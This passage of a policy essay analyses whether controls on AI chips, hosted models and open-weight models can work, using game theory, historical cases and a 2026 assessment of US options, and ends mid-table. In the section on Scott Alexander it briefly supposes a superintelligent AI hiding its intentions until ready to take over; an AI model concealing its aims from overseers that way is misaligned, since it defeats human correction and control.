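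pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If attempts to hold back a technology succeeded half the time, and historians recorded 20 per cent of the successes but 90 per cent of the failures, successes would make up only 18 per cent of the recorded attempts. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

*No True Scotland*, on Maas's blog criticalmaas, takes an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century the Kushan rulers built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning burned them down, and few people now know they existed. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) points out that AI systems which developers decide not to build, or stop building, have also received little study, because they never reach users.

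The evidence for restraint is also biased. Maas looked for cases of restraint, so his 160 cases include few failures and cannot show how often restraint succeeds. They show that restraint is possible, which refutes the claim that nobody ever gives up a promising technology, but they don't show that AI developers are likely to give one up.

### A checklist for AI

Sandberg concludes from his cases that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the rewards are strong, and when many parties are involved. The table combines these conditions with points from Maas and from Barnett and colleagues, and adds whether anyone can correct a mistake. The scores are my judgement of conditions in late 2026.

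| Feature that made control easier | AI chips | Hosted models | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies are slow and expensive to make | Yes | Partly | No |
| Users depend on large, visible equipment | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Few organisations decide who gets it | Partly | Yes | No |
| Few people want it | No | No | No |
| A safer substitute meets most needs | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The supplier can cut off a user later | Partly | Yes | No |
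| The public dislikes it | Partly | Partly | No |

Chips score "partly" on who decides because a handful of companies make them but many dealers resell them. A seller can't take back a smuggled chip but can refuse to repair it or to supply newer chips. Hosted models score "partly" on copying because a competitor can train its own model on their outputs. Published weights score "partly" on equipment because only the largest models need a rack of chips.

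Adding up the scores would be misleading because the rows don't count equally. Encryption software failed mainly on the first row, and published weights fail there too. The best hope for limiting published weights is to control the equipment they run on, which PGP never needed. This might work like the US law of 2006 that barred banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. According to Sandberg, the law prevented a large American online gambling market from growing, although some gamblers got round it. Cloud companies that rent out chips could play a similar part in limiting large open-weight models.

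The scores will also change. Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, expects that once open-weight models are good enough to run AI agents, companies will no longer be able to control agents through their own platforms, and the spread of agents will depend on how much compute is available. For any ability that open models have matched, the hosted column stops mattering and the chips column matters more. The scores in the chips column are also getting worse. Most AI chips are still in American data centres, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly and that nobody knows how many would be too many.

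## Asking whether the claim helps to make itself true

How well a control works depends partly on how hard people try, and people try less when they expect to fail. Someone who tells a senator that AI controls are hopeless may therefore make them less likely to work. If she believes him and drops a bill that would have worked, the AI spreads and his prediction appears to have been correct.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that makes people act in a way that turns it true. He imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, the bank can't pay them all at once, and it fails. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof. Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each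 responds to the other's moves with preparations of its own, and the growing stockpiles help to bring the war about.

He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, which returns on the same date whatever astronomers predict. "Nobody can recall published weights" is like a forecast about the comet, because it was true before anyone said it. "Governments will never agree on limits" is more like the rumour, because each government's decision depends partly on what it expects the others to do. That claim may not be false when first made, since the governments haven't decided yet. A claim is self-fulfilling in this looser sense if people's belief in it makes it true or more likely.

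### From a speech to the spread of a capability

The worry about AI has five steps:

1. An expert whom officials trust says confidently that a control cannot work.
2. Officials, funders and campaigners lower their estimates of its chance of success.
3. They hire fewer inspectors, pay for less research and stop asking for a law.
4. Developers who might have held back conclude that nobody will stop their rivals, and feel excused for publishing.
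5. The capability spreads, and the expert cites this as proof.

Suppose a ministry would value a working control at $300 million, and trying it would cost $100 million. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one-third. If the true chance is 40 per cent and a speech confidently predicting failure lowers the ministry's estimate to 25 per cent, the ministry drops a project it should have funded. If the estimate had fallen from 80 to 65 per cent, the ministry would still have gone ahead. Pessimism is therefore most likely to stop controls that officials already think are barely worth trying.

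American chip controls fit part of this sequence. Congress spent little on enforcing them, and critics then cited smuggling as evidence that the controls could not work. But it isn't clear that Congress spent so little because it thought enforcement was hopeless, since it may have had other priorities.

### Two developers and a threshold

The fourth step is easier to examine as a game between two developers, each with a finished model that would be dangerous in public hands. Each must decide whether to publish the weights without knowing what the other will do. Publishing brings users and reputation worth 2, whatever the other does. Holding back is worth 3 if both do it, because they avoid a disaster and the crackdown that would follow. A developer that holds back alone gets 0, because its rival's release creates the danger anyway and attracts the users.

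| | The other holds back | The other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Publish | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the other developer holds back, holding back is worth 3p on average. That is better than 2 only if

3p > 2, or p > 2/3

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. The outcome is stable if both developers hold back or if both publish, because neither would gain by switching alone.

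Suppose each developer thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 2.25, so both do it. A well-known researcher then announces that developers will no longer hold back, and each developer lowers its estimate to 60 per cent. Holding back is now worth only 1.8, so both publish, and the researcher turns out to be right. The announcement would have changed nothing if the estimates had fallen from 95 to 80 per cent, because holding back would still have been worth 2.4. It also would have changed nothing if they had started at 50 per cent, because both would have published anyway.

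A developer can react to the announcement without believing it, because it will expect a rival that it thinks does believe it to publish. Similarly, a depositor who knows that a bank is sound has reason to withdraw money if they expect other depositors to do so. A claim made on stage to the whole industry may therefore do more harm than the same claim made privately to one company.

Restraint becomes more fragile as the number of developers grows. Suppose holding back has a payoff of 3 only if everybody does it. With five developers who decide independently, each will hold back only if it thinks each of the other four is at least about 90 per cent likely to do so. With ten developers, the figure is about 96 per cent. A little doubt is then enough to end restraint, though with thresholds that high, developers may never have held back in the first place.

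The announcement also has no effect if publishing is worth 4, because holding back is never worth more than 3. Some real decisions look like this. Meta had commercial reasons to publish Muse Spark Open and would probably have done so whatever anyone said about whether AI could be controlled. If models were much more dangerous, developers might be closer to the game in the table. Moonshot and Tencent weakened their models' hacking abilities, which suggests that they saw some value in restraint, though they may have been thinking more about Beijing than about each other.

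A penalty makes restraint less dependent on what developers expect of each other. If a government imposes a fine of f on anyone who publishes a dangerous model, publishing is worth 2 − f, and holding back is better when p is above (2 − f)/3. A fine of 1 lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-third. With a fine above 2, holding back is better whatever the other developer does. Deposit insurance helped to end bank runs in the United States in much the same way, by giving each depositor a reason to leave their money in the bank even if others panicked.

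Merton also thought encouragement alone was a weak remedy. His main subject was racial prejudice, and one of his examples was white trade unionists who excluded black workers as supposed strikebreakers. Some of those workers did take strikers' places, because they were shut out of the unions and many other jobs. Where unions admitted them, black strikebreaking almost disappeared. Merton doubted that educational campaigns could have done as much, since people don't give up such beliefs just because somebody corrects them.

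### Talk of a race with China

The best-studied example of this worry is the claim that America and China are racing to build AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and looked for ways to describe rapid AI progress that would encourage cooperation.

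Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he calls it plausible that the leader could at some point make its advantage last. But he objects to the claim that China is already competing for that advantage.

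Race talk usually includes a claim of political infeasibility, that China will never slow down and so limits at home would be pointless. Lobbyists have used this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said America should "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments regulate less at home and settle for weak statements of principle abroad.

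It is harder to show that the talk worked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost. Lawfare describes advertisements that used China to argue for a moratorium on state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a moratorium from a budget bill, and California and New York later passed laws on frontier AI. The talk may have helped defeat other bills, but legislators reject bills for many reasons, and the failures alone don't show which one mattered.

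Fear of China has weakened the case for limits on American developers, but it has also made limits on chip exports easier to adopt. According to Transformer, the Biden administration imposed them in October 2022 partly because officials believed that the first country to build AI as capable as people would gain permanent dominance.

The race story would fulfil itself if American talk and policy pushed China into a race it had not been running. Rendall and colleagues think this could happen. The evidence that China was not racing is fairly good. Transformer notes that China's national plan for AI in industry doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power for such a project. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build human-level AI.

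There is much less evidence that the talk changed anything in China. The most direct example is an anecdote reported by Transformer. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that America's new AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The article's author wrote a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the report isn't independent support for his view. Chip controls gave Beijing a more concrete reason to build its own industry than any speech did. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington hasn't consistently acted as though it believed the story, because it loosened its limits on Nvidia's H200 chip.

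In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a project like the Manhattan Project for human-level AI. The original project is a precedent for a race based on a mistaken belief. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recalls the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter was one of several steps that led to the Manhattan Project, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build a bomb.

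Roosevelt couldn't have known that, and preparing for a German bomb was reasonable. It may be equally reasonable for a government today to prepare for a Chinese project it can't rule out. Better information about the rival would help more than a more hopeful description of it, which is one reason to fund ways of checking what large data centres do.

Some people argue that racing would be a mistake even if China were racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that usually support a race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race would make war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. In the game, this means the payoff from racing is lower than the racers think. If it were 1 instead of 2, each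 side would need only a one-third chance that the other would hold back to justify holding back itself.

### What nuclear experts stopped considering

Belief that something is inevitable can also limit the policies that officials consider. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) studies American nuclear experts since the 1960s and traces part of their outlook to the word "proliferation", which came from biology, where cells multiply by dividing. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961. The word suggests that weapons spread by themselves and leaves out the governments that decide whether to build them. "Diffusion", the usual word for the spread of AI, has the same drawback, because gases diffuse without anyone deciding that they should.

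Most of the experts expected the number of nuclear states to keep rising, and some of them thought this would make the world safer. Pelopidas argues that if the number must rise, governments can change only the "speed or intensity" of what they already do, and disarmament looks utopian. Officials concentrated on restricting the supply of nuclear technology and neglected why governments wanted a bomb. Yet by his count, 28 states gave up their nuclear ambitions, while only ten obtained the weapon.

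The belief also affected how experts interpreted new evidence. When searchers found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, the experts first suggested, according to Pelopidas, that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion. American intelligence agencies remained suspicious of South Africa long after it had dismantled its bombs.

Pelopidas infers the effect on policy from what experts wrote and what governments did, so he can't show that officials with a different outlook would have chosen disarmament. Belief in inevitability also didn't make officials give up. They tightened controls on supply and offered allies protection, and some approved of bombing reactors. His evidence therefore better supports the claim that talk of inevitability narrows policy than the claim that it paralyses governments. The equivalent in AI would be a debate about how many months a control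 gains, with little attention to what might persuade countries that they don't need the most dangerous models.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

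In terms of the game, Anthropic had promised to hold back whatever the others did, and now it would do so only from a position of strength. A company that had become pessimistic about its rivals would be expected to make this change, which also gave those rivals a reason to be more pessimistic about Anthropic. No other case here comes closer to showing the belief leading to the conduct, but the belief may not have been the main cause. A pause would have been very expensive for a company competing for customers, and Anthropic may never have been willing to do all it had pledged.

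The belief may also have been correct. One company's pause might have changed little while its competitors carried on, just as withholding one model's weights delays a capability very little when other developers publish theirs. In that case, dropping the pledge at least showed governments that they could not rely on it.

Rivals would have had more reason to cooperate if the condition had been "We will pause if you do, and here is how each of us can check" rather than "We will pause if we are well ahead", which doesn't reward a competitor for slowing down. In the game, a developer that can rely on the other's restraint earns 3 by holding back and 2 by publishing. Altman's and Musk's support for Amodei's call to slow down may have improved developers' expectations of each other, although supporting a call is much easier than pausing.

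### Scott Alexander's advice to wait

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is worried about AI, but in August 2026 he advised his allies not to use their political capital to limit open-weight models in advance. He argues that the public hates preparing for a disaster but readily acts after one, so campaigners should press for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

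He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI passes that test, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking with open models doesn't pass it, because the damage would alarm governments long before it became catastrophic. He says the same of bioterrorism, though more cautiously. AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and he expects governments to ban everything after the first deaths. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attack between those two points.

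His advice assumes that pre-emptive limits are politically infeasible. He calls them a "doomed battlefield" where his side would use up its goodwill and still lose. If the people most likely to campaign for a law accept this, the law is less likely to pass, so the prediction helps make itself true.

It may still be good advice. Suppose the campaigners' effort could raise either the chance of a law on open weights from 2 to 6 per cent or the chance of a law on frontier training from 10 to 20 per cent. They should choose the law on training unless they think the one on open weights would do at least two and a half times as much good. Giving up on open weights would lower that law's chances from 6 to 2 per cent, but that could still be the right choice. These figures are invented, but anyone with limited time has to make this kind of comparison.

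Alexander also thinks control is possible, since he expects governments to impose it after the first serious harm. But a ban can't withdraw weights that are already public. If the model that causes the first disaster could also cause a much worse one, the ban will come too late to keep people from using it that way. His advice is therefore safer for hacking, where people can repair systems afterwards, than for biology.

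He probably hasn't had much effect on the outcome so far. By his own account most AI safety organisations were already quietly neutral about open weights when he wrote, so he was mainly defending what they were doing.

### What experiments can add

These cases can't separate the effect of a claim from the reasons people believed it, but an experiment can. Experiments on election forecasts offer an indirect comparison. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. The effect seemed stronger on the leading candidate's side, so people may stop trying when they feel sure of winning as well as when they feel sure of losing.

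Voters also differ from officials, who know more about the subject and whose individual decisions matter more. A closer test would give congressional staff the same facts about a proposed control, but tell half that it "cannot work" and half that it "would delay the spread by about a year". They would then each divide a fixed budget between that control and other measures. This could show whether the wording affects their choices, but not whether the effect lasts through years of budget decisions.

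### Why pessimists should still speak

A true warning that a control cannot work saves effort. If a government believed it could recall published weights, it might spend years funding a recall scheme with money that could have gone to hospitals and power grids. Advocates of societal resilience want this shift in spending.

False optimism is harmful too. In the game, a developer that thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back will also hold back. If the true chance is 30 per cent, holding back has an average payoff of 0.9, compared with 2 for publishing. A government that trusts a leaky control may also neglect its defences, and the public may trust the next control less after the first one fails.

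Alarming forecasts can also change people's behaviour so much that they don't come true, which Merton called the "suicidal prophecy". Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may be an example. Pelopidas says that pessimism about proliferation was supposed to work as a "self-denying prophecy". Whether a forecast discourages people or spurs them on probably depends on whether it comes with something they can do, as Kennedy's did with its call for a test ban.

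But alarm doesn't always lead to restraint. Einstein's letter prompted Americans to build the weapon he feared, and Technology and Society treats the letter as the model for later warnings. So many have followed that people may have become numb to them. The philosopher Carl Mitcham calls this the "ignoring paradigm".

The accusation that a claim is self-fulfilling is also easy to make and hard to test. During the American court cases over segregated schools, people used Merton's theory to argue both for immediate and for gradual integration. Someone who accuses a pessimist of making a control fail still has to show that the control would otherwise have worked.

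### Which claims are most exposed, and how to word them

Claims of political infeasibility are the most likely to help make themselves true, because they are predictions about people who may hear them. The effect is strongest when those people are close to changing their minds and each is waiting for the others. A prediction that Congress won't pass a bill can discourage the few senators whose votes are in doubt, but it will hardly affect a president who has already decided to veto the bill.

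A claim of self-inflicted infeasibility can help to make itself true when it is a prediction. "Someone will publish it anyway" gives every developer an excuse to publish, which can bring about the predicted release. "They needn't have published it" is about a release that has already happened, so the claim can't cause it, and may make the next developer more careful.

Technical claims are the least likely to help make themselves true, but they can when the missing method is one that nobody has tried hard to find. If funders decide that safeguards inside open models can never last, they may not pay for the large tests that could show otherwise. This effect takes years, whereas a political prediction can change a vote within a week.

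A speaker can state a pessimistic view and still help limit its self-fulfilling effect by naming the control, the people who would have to act and the date, and by saying what would change the forecast.

| Sweeping claim | Narrower claim |
|---|---|
| "Nobody can control open-weight AI." | "Nobody can recall Kimi K3. A rule on models that aren't yet public could still work." |
| "Congress will never act." | "Congress has about a 10 per cent chance of passing a licensing law by the end of 2027. A serious accident would raise it." |
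| "China will release it anyway." | "A Chinese developer will probably publish something similar within six months, unless Beijing refuses a licence." |
| "Safeguards always fail." | "No safeguard tested so far has withstood a determined attacker. Nobody has yet tested a large filtered model with a large budget." |

The probabilities and dates in the table are only illustrations. The narrower claims are also easier to check, so a forecaster can't easily use later events to hide a mistake.

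It also helps to give separate figures for whether people will try a control and whether it would work if they did. Someone who hears only that a law has a 4.5 per cent chance of both passing and working may give up, while someone who hears that it is unlikely to pass but would probably work knows that the problem is finding votes. Pelopidas similarly thinks nuclear experts should be as accurate as possible about facts, admit the limits of what anyone can know and challenge the consensus more often.

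Careful wording can't remove the effect completely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival developer will hold back. In the original game that is below the threshold, so publishing the figure may help to end restraint. A higher figure would mislead the developers and might leave them much worse off. She can instead publish the 60 per cent and add that it would be more than enough if a government enforced a fine of 1, which would lower the threshold to one-third.

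## Worked assessment: can the United States restrict open-weight models?

Many people said in 2026 that Washington cannot restrict open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, whose author disagrees, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng giving the usual reason. People share published weights around the world within minutes, Peng says, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

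Peng's reason applies to weights that are already public, but the claim also covers models not yet published and companies that run open models for others. He also accepts that a ban would stop legitimate American companies, which is what some supporters of a ban want.

### From the alarm over Kimi K3 to December 2026

In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, suggested that the Trump administration opposed export controls on open-weight models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) quotes him recalling that policymakers had been "debating a ban" a year earlier.

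The administration's tone changed when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kratsios accused the company of breaking export rules by using Nvidia chips (*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, 2026). The president's team was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect America's lead (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Officials also talked of sanctions. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

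On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They argued that open weights let small firms build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many researchers look for flaws. They asked the government to widen access to computing, invest in shared training data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as an ordinary technique and asked for narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

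Anthropic didn't sign, and on 27 July it published its own statement, "Our position on open-weights models". According to Forlini, Amodei called a ban protectionist and ineffective. He wanted tighter limits on chip exports, action against distillation, and stronger safety tests for both open and closed models. Both sides therefore opposed a ban and disagreed mainly about how dangerous open models are and what to do instead.

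According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Officials and legislators turned to the government's own use of Chinese models. An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed extending such bans to other Chinese models, in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. In early December private American companies could still publish weights and run Chinese models.

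### Models that anyone can already download

Nobody can recall Kimi K3, so the claim that controls are technically infeasible holds for recall. Restricting who uses the model inside the United States is a separate matter, and the government can start with its own purchases.

Two proposals would limit which AI models the federal government can use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to refuse models from ten named Chinese developers, as well as "derivative" models fine-tuned, distilled, compressed or merged from them.

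Officials would struggle to detect derivative models by inspection. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says Alibaba's Qwen models are the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. But the government can make contractors declare what their software contains, and a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. This requirement should work well enough on companies with a reputation and assets to lose.

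Banning private companies from using Chinese models would be legally harder. The obvious emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, doesn't let a president block the import of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's first action against TikTok. Congress has more power to act. In 2024 it passed a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing the law, which shows that a control can survive in court and still lack political support.

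The Commerce Department also used its power over foreign technology in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. The ban soon made the product useless because customers needed constant updates from Kaspersky, whereas someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it without anything more from Moonshot.

The main obstacle to a wider ban is its cost. American models cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text, according to the House report summarised in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). A company spending $10,000 a month on a Chinese model could therefore pay up to $300,000 a month for an American one. In August, about 60 per cent of American requests on the routing service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Nobody knows how many more companies run such models on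 their own machines.

That cost may be falling. The committees wrote in November that America had no competitive open model at the price the market demands, and eleven days later Amazon published Ergo, which scores above Kimi K3. Switching is also easier than it was with telecoms equipment, because an AI company can replace a model without removing hardware. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) say that a congressional committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, that small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and that removing it later cost taxpayers billions. The coding company Cursor told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Its owner, SpaceX, makes the rival Grok models, so politics may not be the only reason.

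A ban on use might therefore reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would barely affect criminals, who would ignore it. It could also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which would have had to break the law or do without the Chinese model it used after the July break-in.

The letter's signers conclude more broadly that defenders need open models as strong as those attackers have. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, replies that equal access is already bad, because attackers can do a lot of damage while defenders are still patching. He wants defenders to have a better model first. The July case is a good reason to exempt security teams from any ban, as the FIREWALL Act does for security research. It is a weaker reason to publish more powerful models, since the one Hugging Face used was already public.

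### Models that American companies have yet to publish

Only a handful of American companies can train a strong open model, and the government knows where they are. Each company holds its weights privately before release, so a rule could work. The doubts are about whether the government has the legal power and political will to impose one.

Export law is the tool that officials have tried most. Khawam advises them to choose the right chokepoint, and for an American developer the clearest one is the moment before publication, because American export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. The January 2025 control on weights likewise exempted published models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that an open model's exemption depended on its licence. A restrictive licence like the one for Muse Spark Open might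 therefore not have qualified.

Commerce gave two legal grounds for its June letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about military-intelligence users, which applies only to items that export law already covers. Commerce could send Meta a similar letter the day before a release. Meta could argue that posting the weights is publication and takes them outside the rules, a question no court has decided. A letter sent the day after the release would almost certainly be too late.

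Commerce could close this gap by changing the exemption, since the rules already control some published encryption software. Congress could do it more securely by statute.

Somebody would challenge a restriction under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the outcome would depend largely on whether weights count as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that the encryption export rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publishing source code, though the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

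Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect distributing weights, because they function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are "pure speech", since developers make them out of human expression, and that restrictions should therefore face strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government has to prove that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

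Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights, since people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. But a judge might give some protection to a file whose main use is to produce text. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

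The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship. A censor has to decide quickly, go to court to make a refusal last, and carry the burden of proof. A system for weights could follow that pattern, with published tests for dangerous abilities, a deadline of a few weeks and a prompt hearing. It would stand a much better chance in court than the June letter. Even strict scrutiny wouldn't necessarily defeat a narrow rule about models that help people make viruses. A ban on all open weights would be far more vulnerable, because it would also cover thousands of harmless models.

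The evidence on political will is clearer. White House adviser David Sacks has championed open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that legislators were advancing a bill to promote American open models. Even the House report, which is deeply hostile to Chinese models, proposes a national programme to build open-weight alternatives. A general ban on American releases is very unlikely while this support lasts. An order holding back one alarming model is much easier to imagine, given what happened to Fable 5.

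A general ban would also achieve little at present. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* warns that it would redirect users to Chinese models, which accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. The best Chinese open models outscore the best American ones, so attackers would lose almost nothing. A restriction would achieve more if an American developer were about to publish a model much better at hacking or biology than any that people can already download. Requiring a licence in that case would delay attackers' access to those capabilities until the next developer caught up.

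### Models that Chinese companies have yet to publish

The United States can't forbid Moonshot to publish a model in Beijing. It can only make the next model harder to build or persuade the Chinese government to block its release. The Chinese government could do so, and has been preparing the legal means since Announcement 48.

Limits on computing may already be having an effect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, is late, and that one source thought the American rule on rented chips could push it into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing.

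A simple model shows what that would mean. If a developer's new model is d months behind the closed frontier when it comes out, and the developer publishes one every T months, then its latest model is on average

d + T/2

months behind. With d at three months, going from a release every six months to one every twelve raises the average from six months to nine. This assumes that the frontier moves steadily and that the late models are no further behind on release day. Other developers would fill some of the gap.

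The reports are weak evidence because they come from unnamed people and appeared within two weeks of the rule taking effect. Models are also often late for ordinary reasons. Moonshot is unlikely to lose everything at once, because operators can apply to keep serving Chinese customers after February 2027, and officials will decide case by case.

Action against distillation works on a shorter timescale than limits on computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that it affects the refinement of existing models, while computing limits matter more for the large training runs behind new ones. Anthropic says its new defences cut the reasoning text that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. It warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other American companies did the same.

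The Entity List would add less than its reputation suggests. It restricts what Americans may supply to a company but does not directly limit downloading that company's model. Leading Chinese developers already can't legally buy the best chips. The House report describes a trade that officials could restrict but haven't, in which American data-labelling companies sell training data to Chinese developers.

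Sanctions could also make it harder to persuade Beijing. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3* warns that a crackdown would undo progress in the safety talks. If the greatest danger is a downloadable model that can help someone make a virus, China refusing to license its export would be worth more than delaying it by several months.

### Companies that host open models

American law easily reaches American companies that host models. Even Truth on the Market, which calls for abandoning export controls, says that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Congress could require hosts to verify customers, watch for dangerous requests and report serious incidents.

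The usual objection is that restriction drives people from supervised services to unsupervised ones, and the most common example is the June shutdown. Besides Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen within two days, though it must already have been working on it. Chinese models were also gaining users because they were cheap. The order probably did more to damage confidence in American suppliers than to push users elsewhere. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron complained that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

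The objection is sound in principle, though, and a little arithmetic shows when it should decide the matter. Suppose hosts catch a share q of the people who misuse a model through them. If a law then bans hosting that model, a share m of all the misusers finds another way to run it, and the rest give up. Before the ban a share 1 − q got away with it, and afterwards a share m does. The ban reduces misuse only if

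m < 1 − q

If hosts catch 20 per cent of misusers, a ban reduces misuse unless more than 80 per cent of them get around it. If hosts catch 90 per cent, a ban increases misuse once more than 10 per cent get around it. Driving people away from supervised hosts therefore does serious harm only where the supervision is good, and hosts that compete on price currently have little reason to supervise well. It makes sense to impose duties on hosts first and to consider bans only for models too dangerous for anyone to host.

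Strict duties would drive some users away too, but a small fraudster may not own the hardware to run a large model, and a bank won't move its work to an unknown foreign host to avoid an identity check. Nobody has published a measurement of m or q for open models, so any estimate of the benefit is a guess.

### July's predictions and their effects

The Entity List additions that Uren considered nearly certain hadn't happened by mid-October, and Kratsios's relaxed position of 2025 changed after Kimi K3. Both had proved unreliable guides to policy within a year. A more reliable guide has been what Congress and industry would tolerate, which so far is restrictions on government purchases and on chips.

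The claim that open models cannot be controlled could also become more true if it shapes the design of safety reviews. Tech Policy Press argues that a mandatory review means little unless the government can ban models that fail it. If legislators exempt open-weight models because they think enforcement is hopeless, a developer whose hosted model is about to fail a review could publish the weights instead, a release that a rule could have prevented.

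### The verdicts

| Target | Which kind of infeasibility applies | Strength of the evidence | What would change the verdict |
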